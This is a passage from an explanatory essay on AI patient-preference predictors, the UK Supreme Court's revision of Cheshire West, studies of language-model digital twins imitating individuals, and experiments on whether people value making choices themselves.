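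They tried the rule on the scenarios from the earlier studies that contained enough information. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Surrogates did better here than their overall 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. The result is impressive for a rule that uses only the patient's medical condition. But the rule makes the same prediction for everyone with a given condition, so it is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority. Relatives may reach the same total by getting some of those patients right and making more mistakes about patients who agree with the majority.

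Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a full proposal in 2014 and called it the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would first survey a large number of people about their circumstances, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics, which might include age, sex, education, religion and marital status, go with which answers. The model would use these to give the probability that a particular patient would want a given treatment.

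Shalowitz and colleagues had already given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. If the model showed that 90% of similar men would refuse them, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would too. They could give the figure to his family, who would still decide, or act on it without a surrogate. People could also state in an advance directive whether they would rather have a relative or the model decide.

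In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed predicting a patient's choice from the patient's own words instead of from a survey of other people. They call their system the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. It starts with a large language model, which has learned from a large amount of text by many authors. Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. This is meant to make the model answer as the patient would. A doctor or relative could describe the situation and receive a prediction with reasons.

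Earp and colleagues quote an example in which the model predicts that John would not want to live without being able to communicate, and cites an email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. They want the family and doctors to weigh such evidence with everything else they know and still make the decision themselves. The family can check whether John wrote the email, but they will find it harder to tell whether the model based its prediction on it, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an answer it reached another way.

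Fine-tuning may also fail to fit the model closely enough to the patient. In a 2024 commentary, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warn that a P4 could fall back on the views most common in its original training text, even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues reply that engineers can control how strongly fine-tuning affects the model, and that only experiments will show how well this works. The risk is greatest for patients with unusual wishes, whom a predictor based on other people would also get wrong.

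### Tests of predictors in 2025 and 2026

In late 2024, Wendler told the medical reporter Stacey Kusterbeck that nobody had yet built and tested an AI version of the predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* reported the first proof of concept in September 2025. Its builders included Starke and Jox, who had doubted the P4. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing and retirement to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

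The researchers trained three models. One used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. To test a model, they divided the participants into five groups, trained it on four and had it predict the answers of the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. All three models predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, which is close to the accuracy other studies have found for surrogates.

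That figure should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting "yes". *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* reports that 65.2% of 1,469 people aged 58 or over, who answered the same Swiss survey in 2019 and 2020, wanted resuscitation. This sample is not identical to the one used for the accuracy figure, but if the proportions were similar, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would be right about only five more people in every 100. The model would still be more accurate than partners, although partners could be less accurate and still respond better to what each person wanted.

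Only 9.3% of the same respondents correctly judged the chance that a 70-year-old would survive resuscitation outside a hospital and later go home. Those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation, so a model that learns from such answers may learn wishes based on a mistake. Suppose a man says yes only because he believes resuscitation usually works. A model that correctly predicts his "yes" will lead his doctors to give him a treatment he would have refused if he had known how seldom it works. Unlike a model that has only his answer, a relative who remembers his reason could correct for the mistake.

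Researchers have also tested whether a language model can learn from a person's own choices. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes an experiment with 50 synthetic patients derived from real people's choices about cancer care. Each patient answered 48 questions, choosing each time between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, received some of a patient's answers and had to predict the others.

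In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested GPT-4 on choices of this kind. It was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a third, its accuracy was 53% after five sample questions, which is close to chance, and 64% after ten, with little improvement after that. It did better when the differences between treatments were more obvious. Newer models may do better. These tests come closer to what Pettit requires than the demographic predictor does, because the prediction depends on what the individual has chosen. But synthetic patients are more orderly than real ones, few of whom will have left a record of similar choices.

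NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from Singapore, reports the highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype asks about a series of scenarios to learn how a person weighs things such as longevity, comfort and independence. NUS Medicine does not give the number of participants or compare the prototype with their relatives, so the figure does not show that it predicts better than a husband or wife would. The team also designed it as a "co-pilot" that helps people think through their values. If participants saw its suggestions before deciding, some of the agreement may have come from its influence on them.

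None of these projects yet decides or guides real patients' treatment, and there is no sign that any hospital routinely uses a predictor. When Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026, they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that Ahmad, the researcher on a project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, had spent most of the year in "the conceptual phase". He planned to use the hospital's patient data, and could check a prediction only if the patient survived and later confirmed it.

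A working predictor would also have to cover the questions doctors face. Ferrario (2025) makes this point in *Patient preference predictors revisited* about intensive care after severe brain injury, where doctors often have little time. A model trained to predict whether someone wants resuscitation would be of limited use to S's family, because S's heart is already beating.

### Whether a good prediction respects the patient

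Suppose the doctors of the man with pneumonia withhold antibiotics because nine in ten similar men would refuse them. If he could speak, he might object that those other men have nothing to do with him. The philosophers Stephen John, in 2014, and Nathaniel Sharadin, in 2018, raised objections of this kind to the patient preference predictor. Sharadin compared using it to convicting someone on statistics alone, and John argued that respect for patients limits how doctors may sort them into groups. Most people would similarly object if a parole board kept a prisoner in jail because people of his race reoffend more often. They would object even if the statistic were correct, because the board could not learn from it what he himself is disposed to do.

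Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler concluded in 2022 that such criticisms give no reason to reject the predictor. One point in favour of their conclusion is that a doctor who consults the predictor is trying to follow the patient's wishes, whereas a parole board acts against the prisoner's. There may also be no better evidence. When relatives guess, they too rely on generalisations, such as that farmers hate hospitals, or on what they would want themselves. A patient without relatives may have nobody who can guess.

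It also matters which facts the predictor uses. If a man belongs to a church that forbids blood transfusions, his membership is evidence of a conviction he would give as his reason for refusing one. His sex or race might predict the same refusal, but he probably wouldn't give either as a reason. A predictor that used only facts that indicate his reasons would be easier to defend as a way of respecting him, although it might be less accurate.

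The critics have a stronger case about freedom. A prediction based on age, sex and race fails the change-of-mind test, so a decision that relies on it doesn't follow the patient's preference, even if it matches that preference. The predictor is no worse in this respect than a relative who consults only his own wishes, since the patient gets no effective freedom from either. It may still be right to use the predictor, because getting the treatment one would have chosen is good for a person in ways other than freedom.

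The P4 is meant to meet this objection by using evidence about the individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that if the patient's messages and records contain relevant evidence of what he wanted, it seems people could read it themselves, and if they contain none, the model has nothing individual to go on. This dilemma leaves out cases like John's, in which the evidence exists but is scattered across 30 years of emails that no relative has time to read. But a program could search his emails and show his family the relevant ones, and nobody would have to trust a prediction. The P4 adds something only if it can combine many weak hints into a prediction that a careful reader would miss, and the tests so far don't show that it can.

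Starke and Jox raised a different objection, that a language model cannot understand a patient's personal reasoning the way someone who has shared his life can. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing what someone wanted can be enough. If a grandfather wants no treatment when his chance of recovering from a coma is below 25%, a doctor can respect this without knowing why. This is a good reply when the wish plainly covers the case, but the reason becomes important when it doesn't. If the grandfather chose 25% because he dreaded being a burden to his wife, and she has since died, his rule may no longer express what he would want.

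Critics also doubt that social media posts are good evidence, because people often post what they want others to see. Earp and colleagues point out that people may also try to look good when they discuss their future care with relatives. They propose using interviews and questionnaires as well, and asking people in advance which data a model may use. To protect privacy, a hospital could run the model on its own computers so that no outside company receives the data.

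In 2023 Jakob Mainz objected that a patient may not want others to decide in this way. A woman might accept whatever her sister decided but hate the thought of an algorithm working out her wishes from her messages. Using the predictor would then go against one of her preferences, even if it correctly predicted her choice of treatment. Mainz presented this as one reason against the predictor and allowed that other reasons might outweigh it. The woman cares about what Sen calls the comprehensive outcome, so doctors who want to do as she would have chosen must not use the predictor.

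One remedy is to ask people beforehand whether they would object to being predicted, but those who never wrote an advance directive have usually not answered this question either. A predictor could estimate whether a patient would object, but only by doing what she might object to. Her relatives could answer for her, but their guess might be no better than their guesses about treatment. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions to improve best-interests decisions. A prediction would then be one consideration among several, and the doctors would not have to claim to be deciding as she would. Errors in the prediction would matter less, but she could still object to having an algorithm study her.

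Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion to use the P4 to draft an advance directive while the person can still decide, which avoids most of these difficulties. If a man of 60 reads the draft, corrects the model's mistakes and signs it, the doctors who later follow it are carrying out his own decision. A poor prediction would then take him some time to correct, whereas the same error at his bedside might lead to his death. He would still have to read carefully, because people may sign a fluent draft without thinking about it. This use cannot help anyone who, like S, has already lost the capacity to decide.

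### Contentment and confinement: *Cheshire West*

Patients such as S cannot show what they want, but many other people who lack the legal capacity to decide where they live can show whether they are happy there. British courts have had to decide whether such a person's happiness affects whether care staff are depriving him of liberty. The answer matters because article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone whom the state deprives of liberty to a proper legal procedure and a prompt review by a court.

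In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered three adults who lacked the capacity to decide about their living arrangements. A majority held that such a person is deprived of liberty if they are under "continuous supervision and control" and are not free to leave. Under this "acid test", it made no difference whether they were content. Berlin similarly held that a prisoner who learns to love his cell is still not free. A resident who likes his care home gets what he wants by staying, but if he wanted to leave, the staff would stop him.

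The UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June 2026. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice under which people without legal capacity could give "valid consent" to their confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings, as long as they did more than acquiesce. All seven justices agreed that he could issue the code, according to the Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). They held that a person can give such consent if he is aware enough of his situation to know, and to communicate, whether he is happy with it. If there is serious doubt about his feelings, nobody should infer consent.

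The justices gave other reasons too. The European Court of Human Rights has never used an acid test but instead looks at a person's whole situation, including how normal it is and what the restrictions are for. The old test also did not distinguish between someone held back by other people and someone whose own physical or medical condition prevents him from leaving. This is a fair point about freedom as well as law, since the people who look after a man who cannot walk are not imprisoning him.

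The new ruling gives contentment a legal importance it lacked before, but it doesn't adopt Sen's claim. Sen asks what a person would choose, and a resident may be happy in one home even though he would have chosen another if someone had shown it to him. On Sen's account, Kim was unfree on the Sunday when the thugs ordered him to stay where he wanted to be. Care home staff, unlike the thugs, are trying to help, but the example shows that wanting to stay is not enough to make someone free. The ruling also interprets only one article of a treaty, the one that protects physical liberty. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England, told providers that the new idea of valid consent does not apply to care and treatment, where the existing rules remain in force.

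Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports on one of the first cases under the new test, in which contentment was not decisive. The case concerned a man of 25 with severe learning disabilities and autism, who lived under continuous supervision and could go out only within limits. The judge found that he could express preferences but did not understand his situation well enough to give valid consent. The judge still held that he was not deprived of liberty, because the restrictions protected him and his life was fairly normal for someone with his needs. The courts are still working out how far this reasoning goes. In October 2026, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* discussed another case under the new test, *TW v Worcestershire County Council*.

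Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, criticises the ruling in terms of arbitrary power and argues that it may breach Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody be detained except by the law of the land. The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports that the charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society fear that many people, possibly hundreds of thousands, will no longer qualify for the independent reviews and advocates that they usually received under the old test.

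Pettit's conditions help explain why these reviews matter to people who seem content. Under the new test, a resident who comes to hate his home withdraws his consent, which may restore the legal safeguards. But somebody has to notice his unhappiness and report it. An independent reviewer could do this even if the staff didn't want it reported. Without one, a resident who cannot write a letter or use a telephone may have to rely on the staff who confine him to report it.

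## Studies of language models that imitate a particular person

Unlike S's family, researchers who work with healthy people can check a prediction by asking the person, and they can ask again two weeks later. They can therefore test digital twins, which are language models given data about one person so that they answer or choose as that person would. If twins did this well, an AI agent could predict its user's choices without asking her, and it could follow her preferences in far more decisions than any companion or doctor could.

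The simplest way to make a twin is to give an ordinary language model the person's interview or survey answers and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. Every twin uses the same model with different text. Engineers can also fine-tune a model on a person's writing or answers, as Earp and colleagues propose to do with patients' emails.

### A thousand interviews and a score of 85%

Much of the later work responds to *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, asking for their life story and then about work, health, money and politics. The researchers gave each transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's backgrounds and attitudes. The participants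 answered the same questions after the interview, and again two weeks later.

The twins gave the same answers as their participants 68.85% of the time. But the participants repeated their own first answers only 81.25% of the time when asked again two weeks later, and it seems unfair to expect a model to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. Park and colleagues therefore divided the first figure by the second to get the twins' normalised accuracy, 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that a twin matches a person's first answers as often as the person does.

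*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% is a normalised score, not a raw rate of agreement, and that the twins were wrong on almost one question in three. Normalising also raises the scores of weak predictions. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, for a normalised score of 0.33. A model given only a participant's age, gender, race and political views scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14 to reach 0.85. Most of the score has little to do with the individual, as with the rule that gives all 100 people A.

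The problem is worse when random guesses do well. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that its twins reached 88% of people's own consistency. Random answers to the same questions reached 72% (59.17 / 81.72).

### Questions close to what the twin has read

In 2026 Park and colleagues revised their paper and repeated the tests with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in almost the same words, which lowered the newer interview-based twins' score from 72.4% to 69.4%. The table shows how often the twins matched people's first answers to the remaining 150 questions.

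| What the model knew about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and political views | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| For comparison, the person two weeks later | 79.5% | 79.5% |

With the newer model, interviews and survey answers together closed almost two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of twins made from demographic facts and the participants' own consistency. Park and colleagues also compared the twins of 200 participants with a generic simulation given no personal information. Twins made from demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with their own participants 61% of the time. Twins made from interviews and survey answers resembled their participants more than the generic simulation, agreeing with them 73% of the time and with the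 simulation 64% of the time.

Many of the predictions were fairly easy, however. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. The other survey answers could be even closer to the question, as when a twin had to predict someone's view of sex before marriage and could read the same person's view of sex between teenagers. An agent that has watched a woman book ten holidays has similarly close evidence when it books the eleventh, but not when she considers moving abroad.

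Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for testing such methods. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. The researchers withheld the answers to a set of well-known psychology experiments and a pricing survey, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them from the rest. The model's predictions scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the participants' own answers when they answered again. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

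Some of the errors were large and all in one direction. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5%. About 45% of the participants said they would refuse the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. If the twins had decided, at least 41 people in every 100 would have received a vaccine they said they would refuse. The argument that the twins made the better choice could also be made for doctors who overrode the wish of Sen's patient.

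### Unfamiliar questions

Several of the same researchers then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Each twin could draw on all of its participant's earlier answers, but the new questions often had little to do with those answers.

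Peng and colleagues scored a twin's accuracy as one minus the distance between its answer and the person's, measured as a share of the scale's range. If a man answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. The twins were given five hundred of each person's answers and scored 0.748 on average. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

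The twins were better at telling people apart than a model given only demographics. Suppose one woman rates her lack of control over her life at 2 and another rates hers at 4. A model given only their similar demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins put the two women in the right order. Correlation across people measures this ability, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. It averaged 0.20 for the twins and 0.145 for demographics alone.

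A correlation of 0.20 is low. If answers follow a bell curve and two people answer a question differently, their twins would put them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 55% using demographics alone. Some outcomes were much easier to predict. For a question about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record. Overall, twins did better on personality and thinking skills, and worse on politics and on questions where people may want to look good.

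Testing twins on famous experiments can make them seem better at imitating people than they are. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training text, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. This casts some doubt on the earlier results of Toubia and colleagues, whose held-back questions came largely from famous experiments.

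Two papers from 2026 report mixed results. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, giving GPT-5-mini a person's full record improved its predictions of that person's ratings, though its written answers were more deliberate than those of the people it imitated. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tests whether models can predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many of the models had a low average error only because their predictions stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 gave the most convincing evidence of picking up differences between individuals, but only to a limited extent.

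Park and colleagues found a substantial gain from personal information, while Peng and colleagues found hardly any. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since partial credit for near misses leaves less room for a good twin to stand out. The questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, or from a long conversation about the person's life, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the earlier answers didn't cover. (Park and two of his colleagues have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they had collected the data and done the first analyses before that.)

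Neither result would be a problem for a company that wants to estimate how many people will buy a new soap. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds twins from existing survey panels, aims for twins whose behaviour could have come from "a similar person". That goal is sensible for market research, where errors about individuals may cancel out, but not for an agent that acts for one particular woman.

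### Choices with real money

Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money, since people have no money at stake when they only say what they would do. Players could earn a bonus of up to $10. In one game, the dictator game, a player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to someone else. Other games tested whether players would trust a partner or contribute to a common fund.

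Personal information did not make the twins more accurate here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the newer twins made from interviews and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29, and those made from demographic facts by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have been off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so their choices were steady enough to be predicted better than the twins did. Fine-tuning a model on the participants' own answers reduced the error to 0.24, mostly because the model gave nearly everybody the same answer.

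The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.66 for the games, but the researchers calculated it across the five games for each person. If people in general hand over more in one game than in another, a model can get a high correlation this way without any information about the individual. Within a single game, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and different people's choices was never higher than 0.12.

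Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they behave when money or reputation is involved. A man may sincerely call himself generous and still keep the $10. The twins also tended to choose what would earn the most, even when they had a longer record of the person. Records of what people have done may predict behaviour better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on observed behaviour improved predictions of later actions. An AI agent with access to years of someone's purchases would have such records, although they would be most useful for predicting similar purchases. The $10 stake is also small, and none of these experiments shows how well a twin would predict whether somebody accepts a job or leaves a marriage.

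### The people whom twins get wrong

The twins often stayed close to the model's default answers, as Starke and Jox warned a P4 might. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they were meant to imitate.

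Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose politics or religious habits were far from the middle. In the tests by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o with demographic facts matched 63% of extremely liberal participants' answers but only 49% of conservatives' answers. With interviews and survey answers, the figures rose to between 66% and 73% across political groups. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap between political groups was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. So a fuller record can remove much of the unfairness, at least for survey questions, although the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew slightly.

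Newer models have helped only a little. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about four points on the survey questions whether it had a full interview or only four demographic facts, so the interview still added about 12 points. The four-point gain may reflect more consistent answers more than a better understanding of the person. When the researchers ran the GPT-4o twins of 100 people twice, the twins gave the same answer only 79% of the time, and after a statistical correction for this inconsistency the two models did equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 was no better overall on the money games. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on their new questions, and neither beat GPT-4.1.

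The newer model also gave more similar answers for people with similar demographics. When it had only demographic facts, its answers had 70% of the spread of the participants' answers, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. A more capable model may therefore stereotype more strongly when it has little information about a person.

### When people contradict themselves

Normalised accuracy treats a person's consistency as the most that anyone could ask of a twin. Whether it is depends on why people contradict themselves. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice, and 82 of them give the same answer both times. At least three explanations fit:

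- Everyone has a settled view but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Two answers then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).
- Eighteen people have changed their minds.
- Sixty-four people have a settled view and the other 36 have none. These 36 answer at random, and half of them happen to repeat themselves.

If people slip when they answer, a twin that always predicted their settled views would match 90 of the 100 second answers, for a normalised accuracy of 1.1. It would be a better guide to their views than a single answer of their own. If people have changed their minds, a twin made from their old answers will be wrong about 18 of the 100, however accurate it was before. If 36 people have no view, a twin has no correct answer to predict for them, and no twin would match more than 82 of the second answers on average.

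Asking a third time would reveal changes of mind, because people who had changed their minds would keep their new answers. It would not distinguish slips from random answers, because in both cases about half of the people who had switched would switch back.

Some of the inconsistency is certainly error. One survey question asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. Park and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 8% of people changed their answer within two weeks, although the facts could not have changed. The GPT-4o twins, which had read the answer in the interview, matched people's first answers better than people's second answers did.

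The evidence counts against widespread changes of opinion between the two rounds. They were only two weeks apart, and the questions that people answered inconsistently tended to be ones that had also proved unreliable in earlier surveys with two years between rounds. This suggests that vague questions or vague opinions explain the inconsistency more than anything that happened to people in the meantime. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, 45.1% of participants refused the vaccine the first time and 44.8% the second, and total demand in the pricing survey hardly changed. Any individual switches must have largely cancelled out, as slips and random answers would. Genuine changes of mind could cancel out too, but a public event would probably move most people in the same direction.

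Park and colleagues made their best twins partly from survey answers that people gave on the first occasion. Those twins matched 72.8% of the other answers from that occasion but only 70.7% of the answers from two weeks later. The twins made from demographic facts lost almost no accuracy. So about two of the 12 points that the twins gained from personal information reflected how people happened to answer that day. Agents act after they have learned about a person, and one that relied on months-old data might lose more accuracy.

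People without a settled view are the hardest for an agent to recognise. If they construct a preference as they answer, as Slovic thought, the preference does not yet exist when the agent makes its prediction. A twin will still produce an answer, and may produce the same one every time. The Claude Opus 5.5 twins answered far more consistently than their participants did, so a twin's consistency did not show that the person had made up their mind.

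Suppose a woman who has bought the same coffee for years orders a different one. Her agent cannot tell from the order whether she clicked on the wrong packet, changed her taste or never cared which coffee she drank. It could correct the order, assuming she made a mistake, and it would often be right. If it asked her, she could correct a mistake, confirm a change or, if she had never cared, tell the agent to choose.

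## Experiments and surveys on whether people want the choice itself

A woman who corrects her agent's coffee order may want different coffee, or she may want to order it herself. An experiment could separate these motives by giving her the same coffee whoever orders it and measuring how much she would pay to order it herself. If she would pay 10p, choosing is worth 10p to her on top of whatever it gets her. Economists call this the intrinsic value of a choice, and they call the benefit of a better outcome its instrumental value.

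Testing whether people want the choice itself is hard because they usually expect to choose better for themselves than anyone else would. Someone who pays to decide may only want a better outcome. She may also overrate her own skill, distrust the other person or enjoy the task.

### Betting on oneself

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating the intrinsic value of a decision right from its instrumental value. Participants could keep or give up the right to decide about a project, and the researchers compared these choices with how much participants valued the money each option could bring. A large majority valued the right beyond its instrumental benefit. But the project also affected other people, so some participants may have valued power over others more than control over their own affairs.

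In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) ran an experiment in which participants had no power over others. A 2012 version of the paper describes the procedure most fully. Students at the University of Delaware looked at each question in a logic quiz for 15 seconds and estimated their chance of answering it correctly. They did the same for questions that an anonymous partner would have to answer, estimating the partner's chance. They then made ten bets. In each, a student chose whether to win $20 for answering one of her own questions correctly or for her partner answering one of his correctly. The screen showed her two estimates but did not show the questions again.

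A student who cared only about money would always bet on whichever of the two she thought had the better chance, herself or her partner. If she gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 65%, betting on herself would cost her $1 on average (5% of $20). Going by their own estimates, the students would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average student gave up 8% to 15% of what she could have expected to earn from the bets.

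Overconfidence can't easily explain this gap. A student who overrates herself also reports too high an estimate, so the 56.4% already includes that mistake. The estimates could also be wrong because the researchers paid students for them through a bet between their own performance and a random draw. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* warns that people who like betting on themselves may exaggerate their chances in such a bet. Owens and colleagues had noticed this too, and it would make the gap they measured too small. A student who claims a 70% chance when she believes 60% seems to bet on herself to earn more, even if she is really giving up money for control.

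Students might also have bet on themselves because they knew so little about their partners. In some sessions the researchers told them how confident their partner was, how well he had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered his question correctly, but this made little difference. Enjoyment of solving puzzles can't explain the bets, since everyone took the quiz whichever way they bet, though students may have enjoyed it more when $20 depended on their own answer.

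Most students followed a consistent rule about how much they would give up to keep control by betting on themselves, and the most common amount was zero. More than a quarter would give up something, and a few would pay to rely on their partner instead.

These bets are about whose skill determines the outcome, which isn't quite the same as who makes the choice. For example, a passenger who would rather drive may still be happy to let the driver choose the restaurant.

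### Rejecting help that changes nothing

Suppose a woman picks a holiday, and her agent replaces her booking with an identical one of its own. She might reasonably feel that it has taken something from her. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2020) tested whether people would pay to undo this kind of replacement.

The experiment involved 604 students at the University of Paderborn in Germany. Half of them had to solve a logical puzzle that looked harder than it was. Each was paired with an observer, who could pay to replace the student's answer with the correct one but didn't know whether the student had already found it. Both earned a bonus if the final answer was correct. Before learning whether the observer had stepped in, the student found out whether her answer was right. She could then pay 10 cents to have her own answer count instead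 of the observer's.

For the 225 students who had solved the puzzle, the two answers were identical, and so was the bonus. Paying 10 cents only ensured that the bonus came from their own solution. About a fifth of them paid, and they would have given up €2.10 on average, or about 26% of the bonus, to refuse the help. If the rest would have paid nothing, the average for the whole group is about 42 cents, or 5% of the bonus.

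Some people press the wrong button or misunderstand the instructions. To measure this, the researchers later offered students two lists of the coins in which they could receive their earnings. The lists differed only in their order, and one cost 10 cents. Significantly fewer students paid for that list than paid to keep their own answer.

This design deals well with the rival explanations. The students knew they were right, so they couldn't be overconfident. They didn't need to trust the observer, because the computer automatically submitted the correct answer for him. They had also finished the puzzle by then. Refusing help couldn't punish the observer either, since he kept his bonus whatever the student did.

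Students might still have refused help to show the observer something. In one version of the experiment, the observer learned only whether a student had refused his help, and about a quarter refused. When he also learned that the student's answer was correct, about a quarter still refused, so they weren't refusing to prove that they were clever. In a third version, he learned that the answer was correct but not whether the student had refused, and the share fell to about 14%. Some students evidently wanted the observer to know that they had refused his help, while others wanted the answer to be their own even if nobody found out.

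The second group is the relevant one for the holiday, because an agent has no opinion of its user that she could change by overruling it. But 14% of the students in that version is only ten or eleven people. The instructions also called the observer's help "interference" and invited students to "resist" it, which may have given some of them the idea. The students had also worked for their answers, whereas a woman whose agent books a holiday before she has thought about it has no work of her own to defend.

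### Paying to choose between equally good options

Freundt, Herz and Kopp came closest to the ideal experiment in *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026). Most of their data come from 1,422 people around the world who took part online in 2021 and 2022. They found two options that a person liked equally, then offered to sell her the choice between them.

The options were lotteries, because a researcher can make a lottery slightly better or worse by changing the prize. Lottery A paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 with a 75% chance, an average of 1,350. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize X, with equal chances. B has the same average as A when X is 2,100, but someone who dislikes risk needs a larger X to find B as good as A. Participants chose between A and B ten times while a computer adjusted X. If a participant chose A when X was 2,300 and B when it was 2,320, the computer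 would set X at about 2,310 for that person.

Participants then learned that either they or an anonymous stranger would choose between A and this new version of B. The stranger's pay was fixed, so he gained nothing by choosing one lottery over the other. In ten further decisions, participants said whether they would choose for themselves at a given price or let the stranger choose. Some prices were negative, so participants would receive a bonus for choosing.

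Let B be what a person expects to gain by getting a better option than the stranger would pick, and let d be the value she puts on choosing itself. She should keep the choice if B + d is greater than the price of keeping it. When she likes both lotteries equally, B is zero whatever the stranger does, so the most she will pay is d. If choosing only matters for what it gets her, d is also zero, and she should hand over the choice whenever keeping it costs money.

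On average, people would pay 67 points to choose, or 5% of the lottery's average value. The median was only 12 points, less than 1% of what was at stake. About 54% of people would pay to choose, at an average of 184 points, while 27% would pay to avoid choosing, at an average of 119 points. The remaining 19% would pay nothing either way.

The sums were tiny. Ten points were worth less than a penny online, so the average person would pay less than 7p. The researchers repeated the experiment at higher stakes with students in a Swiss laboratory, where 1,000 points were worth five francs. The students would pay 43 points on average, or about 22 centimes. The difference from the online result could be due to chance, but we can learn little from such a small range of stakes about how much people would give up to choose their own job or home.

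The result depends on people liking the two lotteries equally. When participants kept the choice, they picked A 49.3% of the time and B 50.7% of the time, but this is limited evidence because the same figures would result if half the people strongly preferred A and the other half B. The earlier choices provide better evidence. About half the participants had chosen so consistently that the computer could identify almost exactly the prize needed to make them like both lotteries equally. For these people, any remaining benefit from picking the better lottery was worth less than 1% of the total, yet they would pay 5.6% to choose.

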